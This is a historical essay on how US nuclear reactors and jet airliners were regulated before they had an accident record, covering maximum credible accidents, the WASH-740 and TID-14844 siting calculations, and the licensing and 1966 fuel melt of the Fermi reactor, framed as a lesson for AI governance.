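# How Reactors and Jet Airliners Were Regulated Before They Had an Accident Record

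## Reactors and jets before there was experience of them

Between about 1950 and 1979, governments approved nuclear power reactors and jet airliners before either had much of an operating record, meaning the flights, flying hours and years of reactor operation completed, and the failures seen in them. That history now matters to artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable AI systems write their own safety plans, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that a growing body of work proposes bringing in methods from older safety-critical industries. Critics reply that such plans worked in those industries because accidents had already shown engineers what to guard against. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a broader complaint, that nuclear technology and AI differ too much for the comparison to be useful. The history of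 reactors and jets can be used to test the narrower claim about accidents.

### How a water-cooled reactor works

A power reactor uses heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam, which drives a turbine. When the nucleus of a uranium atom absorbs a neutron, it may split, giving off heat and two or three more neutrons. If on average one of those splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself at a steady power. In the type of reactor that came to dominate American nuclear power, ordinary water carries the heat away and slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split other nuclei. In a boiling-water reactor, this water turns to steam and goes directly to the turbine. A pressurised-water reactor keeps the water liquid under high pressure and uses it to heat a second circuit, where the steam forms. Operators control the power with rods that absorb neutrons, and pushing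 the rods all the way in stops the chain reaction.

The chain reaction can also get away from them. A power excursion is a sudden, uncontrolled rise in power, and McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, worked out how sudden. A small share of the neutrons, under 1 per cent, emerges some seconds late. Normally the reaction depends on these latecomers, and this keeps it slow enough to control. If someone withdraws the rods so far that the reaction can grow without them, the power multiplies by e (about 2.7) in every interval τ, where

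τ = τ₀ / k

Here τ₀ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next, and k is the fraction of surplus neutrons in each generation, measured from the point where the reaction no longer depends on delayed neutrons. For a large reactor, McCullough and colleagues took τ₀ as a thousandth of a second and k as 0.01, which makes τ a tenth of a second. Power would then grow about a thousandfold in seven such intervals, or 0.7 of a second, which is faster than any operator can react. In most reactors the reaction weakens as the fuel and water heat up, but in many designs this would limit the power only after the core had been damaged. McCullough and colleagues expected mechanical violence comparable to a car crash, nothing like a bomb, and worried about the radioactive material it might release.

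A reactor might release fission products, the fragments of split uranium. Most are intensely radioactive, and they build up in the fuel for as long as it stays in the reactor. McCullough and colleagues considered a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat, or about 60,000 of electricity, roughly the size of the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. A day after shutdown, it would still hold as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. A year of operation would produce about 100 kilograms of fission products. If spread evenly, they would bring a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on a side up to the limit then thought tolerable for daily breathing.

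The same fission products explain why nobody can simply switch a reactor off. Pushing in the rods ends the splitting of uranium, but the fragments go on decaying and giving off heat. For a reactor that has run a long time, the 1955 paper gives this power as

P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

with P₀ the normal power and t the time since shutdown in seconds, for times longer than a second. So the heat starts at about 7 per cent of full power and then falls very slowly. In the 250,000-kilowatt example it is 11,000 kilowatts after ten seconds, 2,700 after not quite three hours, and still 1,700 after a little more than a day. If water keeps flowing past the fuel, this is a nuisance. If it stops, the fuel can melt. Fuel from the Materials Testing Reactor, a government research machine in Idaho, would have melted by its own heat if someone had taken it out and stood it in the open air. A break that drains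 the cooling water, known as a loss-of-coolant accident, is therefore dangerous even when the rods have worked perfectly.

Three barriers separate the fission products from the public. The innermost is the cladding, a thin metal tube sealed around the fuel. The second is the thick steel pressure vessel that holds the fuel and water, together with its connected pipes. The outermost is the containment, a strong and nearly airtight building around the whole. The barriers are not fully independent, because fuel that overheats for long enough damages them in turn, starting with the cladding.

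### What was new about the jets

The big airliners of the late 1940s, such as the Douglas DC-6 and the Lockheed Constellation, had piston engines and propellers and flew at around 300 miles an hour and 20,000 feet. The first jet airliner in service, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It flew at more than 450 miles an hour and at 35,000 feet or above.

Jet airliners had to fly high because their engines burn far too much fuel in the thick air lower down. People cannot breathe at 35,000 feet, where air pressure is less than a quarter of that at sea level, so the cabin has to be kept at about the pressure of a mountain town. The difference between inside and outside is about 7.5 pounds per square inch, or roughly half a ton on every square foot of cabin wall. At 20,000 feet, the same cabin would bear a little over 4 pounds per square inch. Some piston airliners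 already had pressurised cabins, but a load this large was unfamiliar.

Each flight also applies and removes that load once. Metal that easily bears a load can still crack after bearing it thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue. The number of flights ages a pressure cabin more than the hours in the air do, and in 1952 no airliner had made thousands of flights at these pressures.

Close to the speed of sound, the airflow over a wing changes, and an aircraft may shake or respond oddly to its controls. Designers adopted swept-back wings to delay these effects, but those wings tended to require faster landings and longer runways. Jets also had turbine engines, which squeeze air with a spinning compressor, burn fuel in it continuously, and use the hot gas to drive both the compressor and the aircraft. Turbine engines don't pound as piston engines do, and in time they proved much more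 reliable. But their blades work close to the temperature limits of their alloys, and a disc that bursts at full speed can throw fragments through almost anything. Early jet engines also took several seconds to reach full thrust after the pilot opened the throttle, which was a problem when a pilot had to abandon a landing.

### The regulators

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the country's nuclear affairs from 1947. Its main business was weapons, and until 1954 the law gave the government a near-total monopoly of the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC two more jobs, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000), the historian of the AEC's regulatory successor, calls these functions in many respects both inseparable and incompatible. One argument for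 combining them was that few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed for the same experts. The drawback was evident in how officials talked about regulation. Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, lists the agency's many roles, including promoter, subsidiser, publicist, guarantor of safety and inspector. The arrangement lasted until 1975, when a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

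The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, provided some independence. It grew out of a committee set up in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller and took the ACRS name in 1953. It reviewed reactor proposals and advised the commissioners, who made the decision. The NRC's *Part II: Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* quotes Teller recalling that the original committee was "about as popular—and also necessary—as a traffic cop".

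American aircraft had two regulators until 1958. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. The Administrator of Civil Aeronautics, who headed a separate agency, applied the rules to particular aircraft and issued type certificates, which were official approvals that a design met the rules. That year Congress made a new Federal Aviation Agency responsible for both writing and applying the safety rules, and left accident investigation with the Board. In Britain the Air Registration Board, whose council included aircraft makers, airlines and insurers, examined new designs and advised the minister responsible for certificates of airworthiness. The AEC's conflict of interest was unusually sharp but not unique, because the American aviation authorities also had a legal duty to encourage the industry they policed.

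### Why the trials had to be on paper

Teller explained most clearly why reactors were different. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), in a passage that Devanney reproduces, he wrote that American industry had always progressed by trial and error, but that this was intolerable with reactors. A mistake in building a car might kill up to ten people and a mistake in an airplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a mistake that released a reactor's radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. In the version the NRC quotes, he concluded that "the trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic". Teller's committee asked designers to imagine the worst plausible mishap, later known as the maximum credible accident, and to show that the reactor could prevent or withstand it.

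Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, thinks that even a major release would do far less harm than Teller feared. That dispute matters for how strict the rules should have been, but less for how reactors were actually regulated, because the people who approved them acted on Teller's view. In Teller's comparison, aircraft were different from reactors because an industry could survive a crash, terrible as it was, and learn from it.

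The committee's first engineer raised at the start the objection now made about AI. He told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience, not theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to establish any safeguards. He resigned after the first meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. The committee went ahead using theory because it had little else to rely on.

The United States did have a little experience with reactors, having run them since the war to make plutonium for bombs, above all at Hanford in Washington State. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) lists what followed: an experimental reactor in Idaho that produced small amounts of electricity in December 1951, the Materials Testing Reactor in March 1952, and a year later the land-based prototype of the engine for the submarine *Nautilus*. The first civilian reactor,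 a small one on a college campus in North Carolina, started in September 1953. Engineers learned a good deal from these reactors about controlling a chain reaction and handling radioactive material, but less about power stations. The Hanford reactors had graphite cores, ran at modest temperatures and stood in near-desert, while a utility wanted a reactor that heated water at high pressure and stood near its customers.

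There was more earlier experience to draw on for jets. Air forces had flown them since 1944, and airlines had decades of experience with piston aircraft, including many fatal accidents. Commercial airplanes had 51 in 1929 alone, according to an LSE blog's review of a book on flight safety. This experience, too, applied only partly to jet airliners. A fighter might fly a few hundred hours in its life, with a small cockpit to pressurise and a pilot who could bail out, whereas an airliner had to fly thousands of hours a year with a cabin full of people who had no such escape.

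### Three meanings of a missing record

"No accident record" can describe quite different predicaments, and arguments about new technology often slide from one to another.

The lack of an accident record may mean that there have been no accidents yet. This was nearly true of reactors in 1955. An accident at Chalk River in Canada had wrecked a reactor's core in 1952 but killed no one, and McCullough and colleagues wrote that there had been essentially no accidents with serious consequences. They thought that reactors were "deceptively safe", that only luck had prevented deaths in a runaway, and that the luck could not last. The AEC, however, took confidence from the good safety record of its experimental reactors.

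The lack of an accident record may also mean that a technology has operated too little for anyone to infer its accident rate, whether or not something has gone wrong. Suppose a hundred reactor-years pass without a serious accident. If the true rate were one accident in 33 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so the record rules out only rates worse than that, and one in 33 is far too high for a reactor near a city. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives an extreme case from aviation, where regulators commonly want critical sub-systems to average at least a billion hours between failures. Demonstrating that directly would mean running a test system without failure for more than 114,000 years. Airlines fly so many near-identical jets that they eventually accumulate the missing hours in service. Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied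 ever to do the same, so waiting longer would not solve the problem for them.

The third possibility is that there has been plenty of operation and many accidents, but no experience of the failure that matters. This was the main problem with jets. The industry had learned about weather, engines, navigation and pilots from the crashes of 1929 and the two decades after them, but almost nothing about how a pressure cabin would hold up after its thousandth climb to 35,000 feet. Reactors had this gap as well as the other two. Walker lists questions that their early operation had left unsettled, including how radiation changes the properties of reactor materials, how steel holds up under stress inside a reactor, and how to limit exposure in a large accident. With such questions open, deciding that the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", as C. Rogers McCullough, by then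 chairman of the ACRS, told Congress in 1956.

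## Working out the worst accident on paper

Teller's committee tested proposed reactors on paper, using a document called the hazard summary report. In it, the designer described the reactor and its surroundings, traced the effects of the worst plausible accident on people living nearby, and explained how the design would handle such an accident.

One such report, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, covers an experimental reactor known as the ARE. The main text describes the distribution of population and the vital industries in the area. Appendices cover the reactor's simulated response to disturbances, the local climate, the ground water, the bedrock, and the spread of airborne material after what the engineers called the "ARE catastrophe".

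The North Carolina college went through the same exercise for its small campus reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the committee asked the college about a runaway chain reaction, about a large release caused by fire, sabotage or an earthquake, and about everyday leaks. None of these had happened at a campus reactor before, because this was the first one. The college chose a type of reactor in which the reaction weakens strongly as it heats up, so that even a careless student could hardly make it run away. The college also added interlocks, and very dense concrete shielding to discourage saboteurs.

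### Safety by distance

A large reactor held far more radioactive material, and the committee's first answer was to keep people away from it. By 1948, according to Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, it had a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor that the operator had to control:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of this exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that the reactor had no containment and that half of its fission products escaped in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and the time people would need to leave. Someone at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, a dose that would make almost anyone ill and kill some. Beyond the edge lay a "hazard area" where people could live, but with no large towns or important industries. The committee thought no formula could set its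 limits, because they depended on the local weather, terrain, water and earthquakes.

Under this rule, a reactor producing 10 megawatts (10,000 kilowatts) of heat needed a radius of one mile, and one the size of Shippingport, at 250 megawatts, needed five miles. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would have needed a radius of 0.01 × √3,000,000, or a little over 17 miles. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the rule required about a third of a square mile of land per megawatt of heat. The 3,000-megawatt plant would have needed more than 900 square miles, with its electricity customers outside that area.

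The government could find that much land in Idaho or at Hanford, but utilities could not, and they also wanted short transmission lines. General Electric's engineers got around the problem by putting a submarine reactor inside a large steel containment at West Milton, New York, some 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. Argonne National Laboratory's research reactor near Chicago soon had a gastight concrete building, and Shippingport had containment too. After that, American designers provided containment for every power reactor except some gas-cooled ones and a few experiments at remote sites.

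Containment allowed reactors to be built much closer to cities, but there was no rule for how close. In 1956 the AEC commissioner Willard Libby told a senator that there would always be a "reasonable distance" between a reactor and a big city. What counted as reasonable was left to engineering judgement at each site.

### If the containment failed

Companies would not build reactors without protection from the ruinous lawsuits that could follow if a containment building failed. Congress was considering a law under which the government would cover part of the damages, and in July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how large those damages could be. The AEC gave the study to Brookhaven National Laboratory, although the two officials who planned it warned that the researchers could do little more than make "intelligent guesses" on many crucial points.

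In March 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 described a hypothetical but typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, beside a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city. The site boundary was 2,000 feet from the reactor. WASH-740 assumed that the reactor had run for 180 days, long enough for most of the dangerous fission products to build up, and then considered three releases.

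In the mildest case, all the fission products escaped from the core but none left the containment. Nobody outside was likely to be hurt, and the public's losses came from evacuation and from land that was temporarily unusable. In the middle case, the more volatile fission products and 1 per cent of the strontium reached the open air. In the worst case, half of all the fission products did. The team then worked out where the material would go by day and night, in dry weather and rain, and for two particle sizes.

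For the worst release, the estimates ran from no deaths to 3,400, from no injuries to 43,000, and from half a million dollars of property damage to about 7 billion. The famous figures for deaths and damage are the highest of these estimates, which varied mostly because of the weather and the particles. The researchers assumed the 50 per cent release rather than deriving it from a sequence of failures, and the 1948 distance rule had used the same fraction. They chose pessimistic values where they were unsure, but declined to call the result an upper limit because a bad enough combination of conditions could do more damage.

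The experts they consulted thought such an accident very unlikely, but none could show how unlikely. That summer Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the government's cover to 500 million dollars, a fourteenth of the worst-case damage. When Brookhaven reworked the study in 1964 and 1965, the results were worse, simply because power reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and 17 billion dollars in damage. The AEC did not publish them, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

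### Choosing an accident to design for

WASH-740 served its purpose as a study of liability, but regulators could not use its worst case to approve reactors. Requiring protection against the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from any town, while assuming that every safeguard worked would have allowed them in the middle of a city. The maximum credible accident was a standard between these extremes. By about 1960 the AEC's staff and the ACRS, its outside advisers, had settled on a working definition of it as the single equipment failure or operating error that would lead to the most hazardous release of any credible accident.

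The assumed worst accident for a water-cooled reactor was a complete break of a large pipe. The water escapes and flashes into steam. Any sprays or pumps meant to keep the fuel from melting break down or are too weak, so the heat of the fission products melts it. The cladding and the cooling system both fail, and some of the fission products pass into the containment, which holds.

The staff had no fixed limits for judging such an accident when they reviewed Elk River, a small plant planned for Minnesota. In 1958 the company assumed that the whole core melted and that all its radioactive iodine reached the containment, which leaked at the rate the design allowed. Someone who stood at the site boundary in the path of the leak for eight hours would receive a dose of 4,800 rem to the thyroid gland, which collects iodine. (The rem measures radiation dose by the harm it does to tissue.) The staff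 and the ACRS agreed that accepting this figure might imply a standard that was "much too high". They looked for design changes and research that might bring the real dose down, but still recommended the site, on condition that the containment met its leak rate and that the company acquired more land.

The commissioners wanted to know whether the ACRS had treated other sites the same way. The committee believed it had been consistent, but it had no written standard to cite. In 1959 the AEC proposed exclusion distances of a quarter to three-quarters of a mile, but it withdrew the proposal because industry opposed it so strongly.

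### The 1962 site criteria

Clifford Beck, who led the AEC staff's work on hazards, tried again in 1960 with dose limits in place of fixed distances. His draft became Part 100 of the federal regulations on energy, which the AEC approved in March 1962. It drew three boundaries around a reactor:

- The exclusion area had to be large enough that someone at its edge, in the two hours after the release began, would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
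- The low population zone around it had to be large enough that someone at its outer edge would stay within the same limits while the entire radioactive cloud went by.
- The nearest population centre of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of the low population zone.

To convert doses into distances, an applicant needed to know how much radioactive material would reach a given point. DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) supplied a method in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, better known as TID-14844, and were unusually frank about their assumptions.

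| Step | What they assumed | How far out it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Release from the core | All of the noble gases (xenon and krypton), half of the halogens (chiefly iodine), 1 per cent of the solids | A guess, probably on the high side; in theory the total could be six times larger |
| Iodine sticking to surfaces in the building | Half of it | Pessimistic: the real reduction might be 3 to 10 times, not 2 |
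| Leak from the containment | A constant 0.1 per cent of its contents a day | Pessimistic by 5 to 10 times, provided the building holds, because the pressure would fall |
| Wind direction | No change for the whole leak | Pessimistic by 2 to 50 times if the leak lasts for days |
| Mixing in the air | A temperature inversion, which keeps the cloud close to the ground | Pessimistic by 5 to 1,000 times in the conditions found about three-quarters of the time; at some sites, occasionally too hopeful |
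| Shielding by walls and hills | None | Pessimistic by 2 to 1,000 times for radiation coming straight from the building |

The arithmetic for iodine-131, the most important isotope, goes as follows. After long operation a reactor holds about 25,100 curies of it (the curie is a unit of radioactivity) for each megawatt of heat. Half leaves the core, and half of that stays in the air of the building. At 0.1 per cent a day, about one part in 12,000 of what is in the air leaks out in two hours. That puts 0.52 curies outside. Someone standing downwind then breathes in

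A = R × Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

where A is the amount inhaled, R the breathing rate, Q the amount released and u the wind speed. The two σ terms describe how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards, and each grows as the distance to the power 0.75. At one kilometre, in a wind of one metre a second, the thyroid dose comes to about 0.19 rem. The other isotopes of iodine raise it to about 0.36 rem for each megawatt, so the dose reaches 300 rem with a reactor of about 850 megawatts.

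Because the product of the two σ terms grows as the distance to the power 1.5, the distance needed to limit the dose to a given level grows as the reactor's heat output to the power two-thirds. A U.S. government memorandum of May 1961 has the same exponent in its formula for the draft criteria. DiNunno and colleagues' table gives an exclusion distance of 0.67 miles at 1,000 megawatts of heat and 0.88 miles at 1,500, the highest output it lists. If the same relationship held at 3,000 megawatts, the distance would be about 1.4 miles, compared with 17 miles under the 1948 rule.

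The outer boundaries restricted industry more. At 1,500 megawatts the nearest population centre had to be 17.7 miles away, and at 3,000 the same extrapolation gives 28 miles. But these distances did not account for water sprays that wash iodine out of the air in the containment or filters that trap it. DiNunno and colleagues thought these might reduce the iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. A tenfold reduction would divide the distance by about 4.6, cutting 28 miles to six. The final criteria encouraged applicants to make such arguments, so a utility that wanted a big reactor near a big city had a strong reason to add safety equipment and to claim that it would work.

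### Where the limits came from

The dose limits were less well founded than the physics. The 25-rem limit was the dose that a national committee on radiation protection had recommended disregarding in a radiation worker's record if it occurred once in a lifetime, in an accident or emergency. DiNunno and colleagues insisted that neither limit was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. They described both as reference values for comparing sites, on the understanding that a major accident was extremely unlikely.

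The thyroid limit of 300 rem had even less basis than the whole-body limit of 25 rem. An Atomic Energy Commission draft called both numbers conservative. Yet when the ACRS asked about them in March 1961, the agency's director of biology and medicine said that the standards groups had no generally accepted emergency figure for iodine, and Mazuzan and Walker call the 300 rem "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge objected that the official bodies set the thyroid limit for workers at six times the whole-body limit, a ratio that would give 150 rem. The difference mattered because the thyroid dose determined the distances for large reactors, and halving the limit would have made each distance almost 60 per cent longer.

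The factor of one and a third for towns had no technical derivation either. The AEC kept it because the distances it produced roughly matched sites it had already approved. The same was true of the method as a whole. DiNunno and colleagues applied it to the Dresden plant in Illinois and got an exclusion distance of half a mile, exactly what the plant had. For Indian Point, near New York City, they got 0.48 miles against an actual 0.30, which the AEC's staff excused because the plant had a double containment. The match at Dresden is little evidence that half a mile was safe, since the method was meant to produce distances "generally consistent with current siting practices". The criteria put the judgement of the 1950s into a form that other people could apply, but did not test that judgement.

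Leslie Silverman, the chairman of the ACRS, wrote in 1960 that no experimental or empirical data could prove the chosen numbers accurate, and the committee feared that the public would read certainty into them. Beck admitted that the numbers were arbitrary but thought them better than a wholly subjective procedure. He expected applicants to do research to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors deserved better numbers. The two sides compromised by calling the criteria "guides", and after industry also objected, the AEC moved the sample calculation from the regulation to the separate technical paper. In its press release, *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962), the agency claimed an objective basis for siting only "to the extent that current reactor technology allows".

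### The trouble with "credible"

The whole calculation depends on the accident chosen at the start, and that choice rested on expert opinion. During the argument over Elk River, a member of the ACRS pointed out that the committee had assumed a maximum credible accident at every site without ever discussing how probable one was. The regulators also could not be sure that they had thought of every possible accident. Their definition started from a single failure or error, which drew attention towards one dramatic break and away from several small faults occurring together. General Electric, which wanted the AEC to adopt probabilities, later complained that the agency's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, a complaint Wellock calls prescient.

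Designers did not have to provide equipment against an accident that experts had judged incredible. Containments, for instance, did not have to withstand the bursting of the pressure vessel. The AEC also left the most severe accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency asked for more than judgement to support that figure, but the AEC had nothing more to offer.

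Beck's staff thought an accident worse than the credible one was possible, and they included the distance to the nearest population centre partly to protect against it. They considered a case in which the containment failed and released all the noble gases and a quarter of the halogens in one puff. They wanted nobody in the town to receive a fatal dose in that case, but people living closer to the reactor had no such assurance.

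Defenders of the method can reply that it requires less knowledge than its critics suppose. In 1950 Teller's committee said that a demonstrated probability of one in a million would settle its worries about the Hanford reactors. General Electric, which ran them, tried to produce such estimates but had too little operating experience and computing power. A bounding case, meaning one chosen to be at least as bad as anything else that could plausibly happen, does not require such estimates. An engineer who assumes that a pipe has broken completely, the worst break possible, does not need to know how often pipes break. If the plant can cope with that, it can cope with smaller breaks of the same kind. DiNunno and colleagues add that the search for the worst case often reveals accidents that designers can then guard against.

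This is a good defence of much of the calculation. Physics limits how much iodine a core contains and how much heat it gives off after shutdown, and neither limit depends on an accident record. The defence is much weaker for the containment, which reduces the calculated dose more than any other single item. In the calculation, only one part in 12,000 of the material in the containment's air leaks out in the first two hours. Engineers could measure the leak rate of a finished building by pumping it full of air, but this test could not show that the building would survive the accident it was meant to contain. DiNunno and colleagues wrote that if the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would be "many orders of magnitude" greater.

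Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, recalled that "we had counted on containment to keep any radioactivity from escaping in every case", so that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside. He said this confidence ended in 1966, when reviewers of two much larger plants realised that a molten core might break through the containment.

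## Permission to build before safety was proved

An engineer needs a design to calculate a reactor's worst accident, but in the 1950s companies often wanted to start building before they had a finished one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed this by splitting approval into steps. A company obtained a construction permit, built its plant, and then applied for a licence to operate it. Justice William Brennan described the scheme in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), which grew out of the first reactor licensing decision contested before the AEC.

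| Step | What the AEC had to find | What could stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | "Reasonable assurance" that a plant of the general type proposed could run at that site without undue risk to the public | Technical information the applicant did not yet have, if it explained why and said when it would supply it |
| Operating licence | That the finished plant matched the application and its final design gave the public adequate protection | How the plant would behave at high power |
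| Each increase in power | That the plant would still meet the safety standards at the new level | How it would behave at levels above that |

The AEC deliberately made the permit easy to get. According to Walker, its officials knew that people could reasonably object to starting construction with safety questions unanswered, but they saw no alternative while the technology was immature and the government wanted it developed quickly.

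In power-ascension testing, engineers raise a reactor's power in steps. A reactor run at lower power produces less heat after a shutdown, so a cooling fault is much easier to survive at 1 megawatt than at 200. At each step, engineers compare temperatures, coolant flow and control rod positions with their predictions, and look for the cause of any difference before raising the power again.

### A fast reactor near Detroit

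In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder. Liquid sodium carried the heat away, and there was no water to slow the neutrons. Spare neutrons made plutonium fuel from a surrounding blanket of uranium-238, which is not itself a fuel.

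Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. If a fast reactor's fuel melts and collects in a compact mass, the chain reaction can start again, possibly with explosive force. Water-cooled reactors mostly avoid this problem.

Engineers had little experience to go on. The government's Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity, while Fermi was planned to produce 100. In some conditions the Idaho reactor's chain reaction grew stronger as the core heated up, the opposite of what designers want. On 29 November 1955 scientists investigated this by raising the power with the coolant flow sharply reduced. The operator misunderstood an order and used the slow control rods to stop the reaction, and within two seconds part of the core had melted. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that bent in the heat.

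The ACRS reported on the Fermi reactor on 6 June 1956. Mazuzan and Walker quote its view that no industrial group had proposed a reactor of similar power that went so far beyond existing knowledge. The committee had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but it lacked the information to say that the reactor would be safe at that site and could not tell whether experiments would provide that information in time. It wanted proof that the reaction would weaken as the core heated, and tests of whether melted fuel could collect and burst the containment. It urged faster work on a larger government breeder, the only one planned that could serve as a prototype. The AEC expected to start that reactor in 1959, about when the company hoped to start its own.

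Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, thought experiments could resolve the temperature question well enough for the company to settle the rest with low-power tests at the completed plant. He thought it unlikely that experiment or theory would settle the meltdown question for every member. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

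Brooks himself worried mainly that new technology always surprised its designers, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail". He wrote that a prototype was chiefly a way of finding these surprises. This is a serious objection to two-step licensing, because an applicant's promise to answer a list of questions doesn't cover those nobody has thought of.

### The permit and the withheld report

On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend. The commissioners had not yet voted on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee, to support a request for research money.

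The AEC then refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan. It asked Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to keep its copy confidential, saying that advisers had to be able to speak freely. But Mazuzan and Walker found that the AEC's licensing chief had already given the company a copy in mid-June. In October the agency released the report and admitted that asking for secrecy had been a mistake.

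The AEC's staff agreed that nobody could yet show the reactor to be safe, but expected the company's tests and the government's breeder programme to supply the missing evidence. In early August the commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit until an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements. But he feared that waiting would delay an important programme, and he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. At his urging, the AEC stressed that the permit was conditional.

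Critics were only partly fair in accusing the AEC of ignoring its advisers. The ACRS's chairman, McCullough, told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to more research. But the AEC had committed itself to a site near two cities before it had the results of that research. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made ACRS reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application.

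### The unions' lawsuit

On 31 August 1956 three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They acted partly out of concern for safety and partly because organised labour wanted the government to play a larger part in building nuclear plants. The AEC held long hearings and confirmed the permit in 1959. A year later a divided appeals court set that decision aside, ruling that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

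The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961, by seven votes to two. Brennan, writing for the majority, argued that Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step process. Under the AEC's regulation, the decision to grant a construction permit concerned only the "general type" of reactor and was based on information that was by definition incomplete. He thought this sensible in such a fast-changing field, because engineers might solve a problem during construction. The AEC had followed the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and Congress had known about it without objecting.

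The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a licence after the owners had spent heavily on the plant. Brennan replied that the law forbade the AEC to consider that spending. The company was building at its own risk and might never get a licence. If it did, it would still have to raise the power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this naive. Once millions had been invested, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", partly because the owners wanted their money back and partly because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He pointed out that the AEC itself had said that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of a significant release. He read the Act as requiring the AEC to settle the question of safety before it issued the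 permit.

### The fuel melts

The company ran its reactor at no more than 1 megawatt of heat until the end of 1965, when it received a licence for 200 megawatts. The reactor reached 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 in April and 100 in July. Some fuel assemblies, the bundles that hold the fuel, ran hotter than they should have. The operators suspected a blockage and moved assemblies around to investigate.

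On 5 October the operators were slowly raising the power again. Tashimo's *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi* (1970) reports that at 31 megawatts they noticed that the control rods were further out than normal and the sodium leaving several assemblies was too hot. A detector also picked up a few fission products. The operators carried out an orderly shutdown, and nobody was hurt. Two assemblies had partly melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* puts the damage at nearly 40 per cent of one and about 25 per cent of the other.

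A loose piece of zirconium had caused the meltdown by blocking about 97 per cent of the sodium flow to the two assemblies. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, writes that the builders had installed the piece below the core in 1959 to reduce the harm from a severe accident.

The accident supports Brooks's warning about surprises. The ACRS had asked about temperature effects and collapsing fuel in 1956, three years before the builders added the zirconium that came loose. A prototype would have revealed the fault only if it had included the same part and that part had also come loose. Power-ascension testing did not reveal the fault in time either, even though the reactor had already run at more than three times the power at which the damage was discovered. But the low power on the day of the accident limited the heat left in the damaged fuel after shutdown.

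The melted fuel did not set off the explosion the ACRS had worried about, but that is reassuring only for a small melt at low power. The owners removed the remaining zirconium pieces, installed better monitoring, and planned to return to full power in February 1970. The plant, which cost $85 million according to Time magazine, never resumed regular operation, and by 1974 its owners were dismantling it.

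### Can a regulator refuse a finished plant?

The AEC had the legal power to refuse permission to operate a finished reactor, and the industry took the threat seriously. In 1954 company witnesses complained to Congress that a firm might spend large sums on a reactor and then be forbidden to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged.

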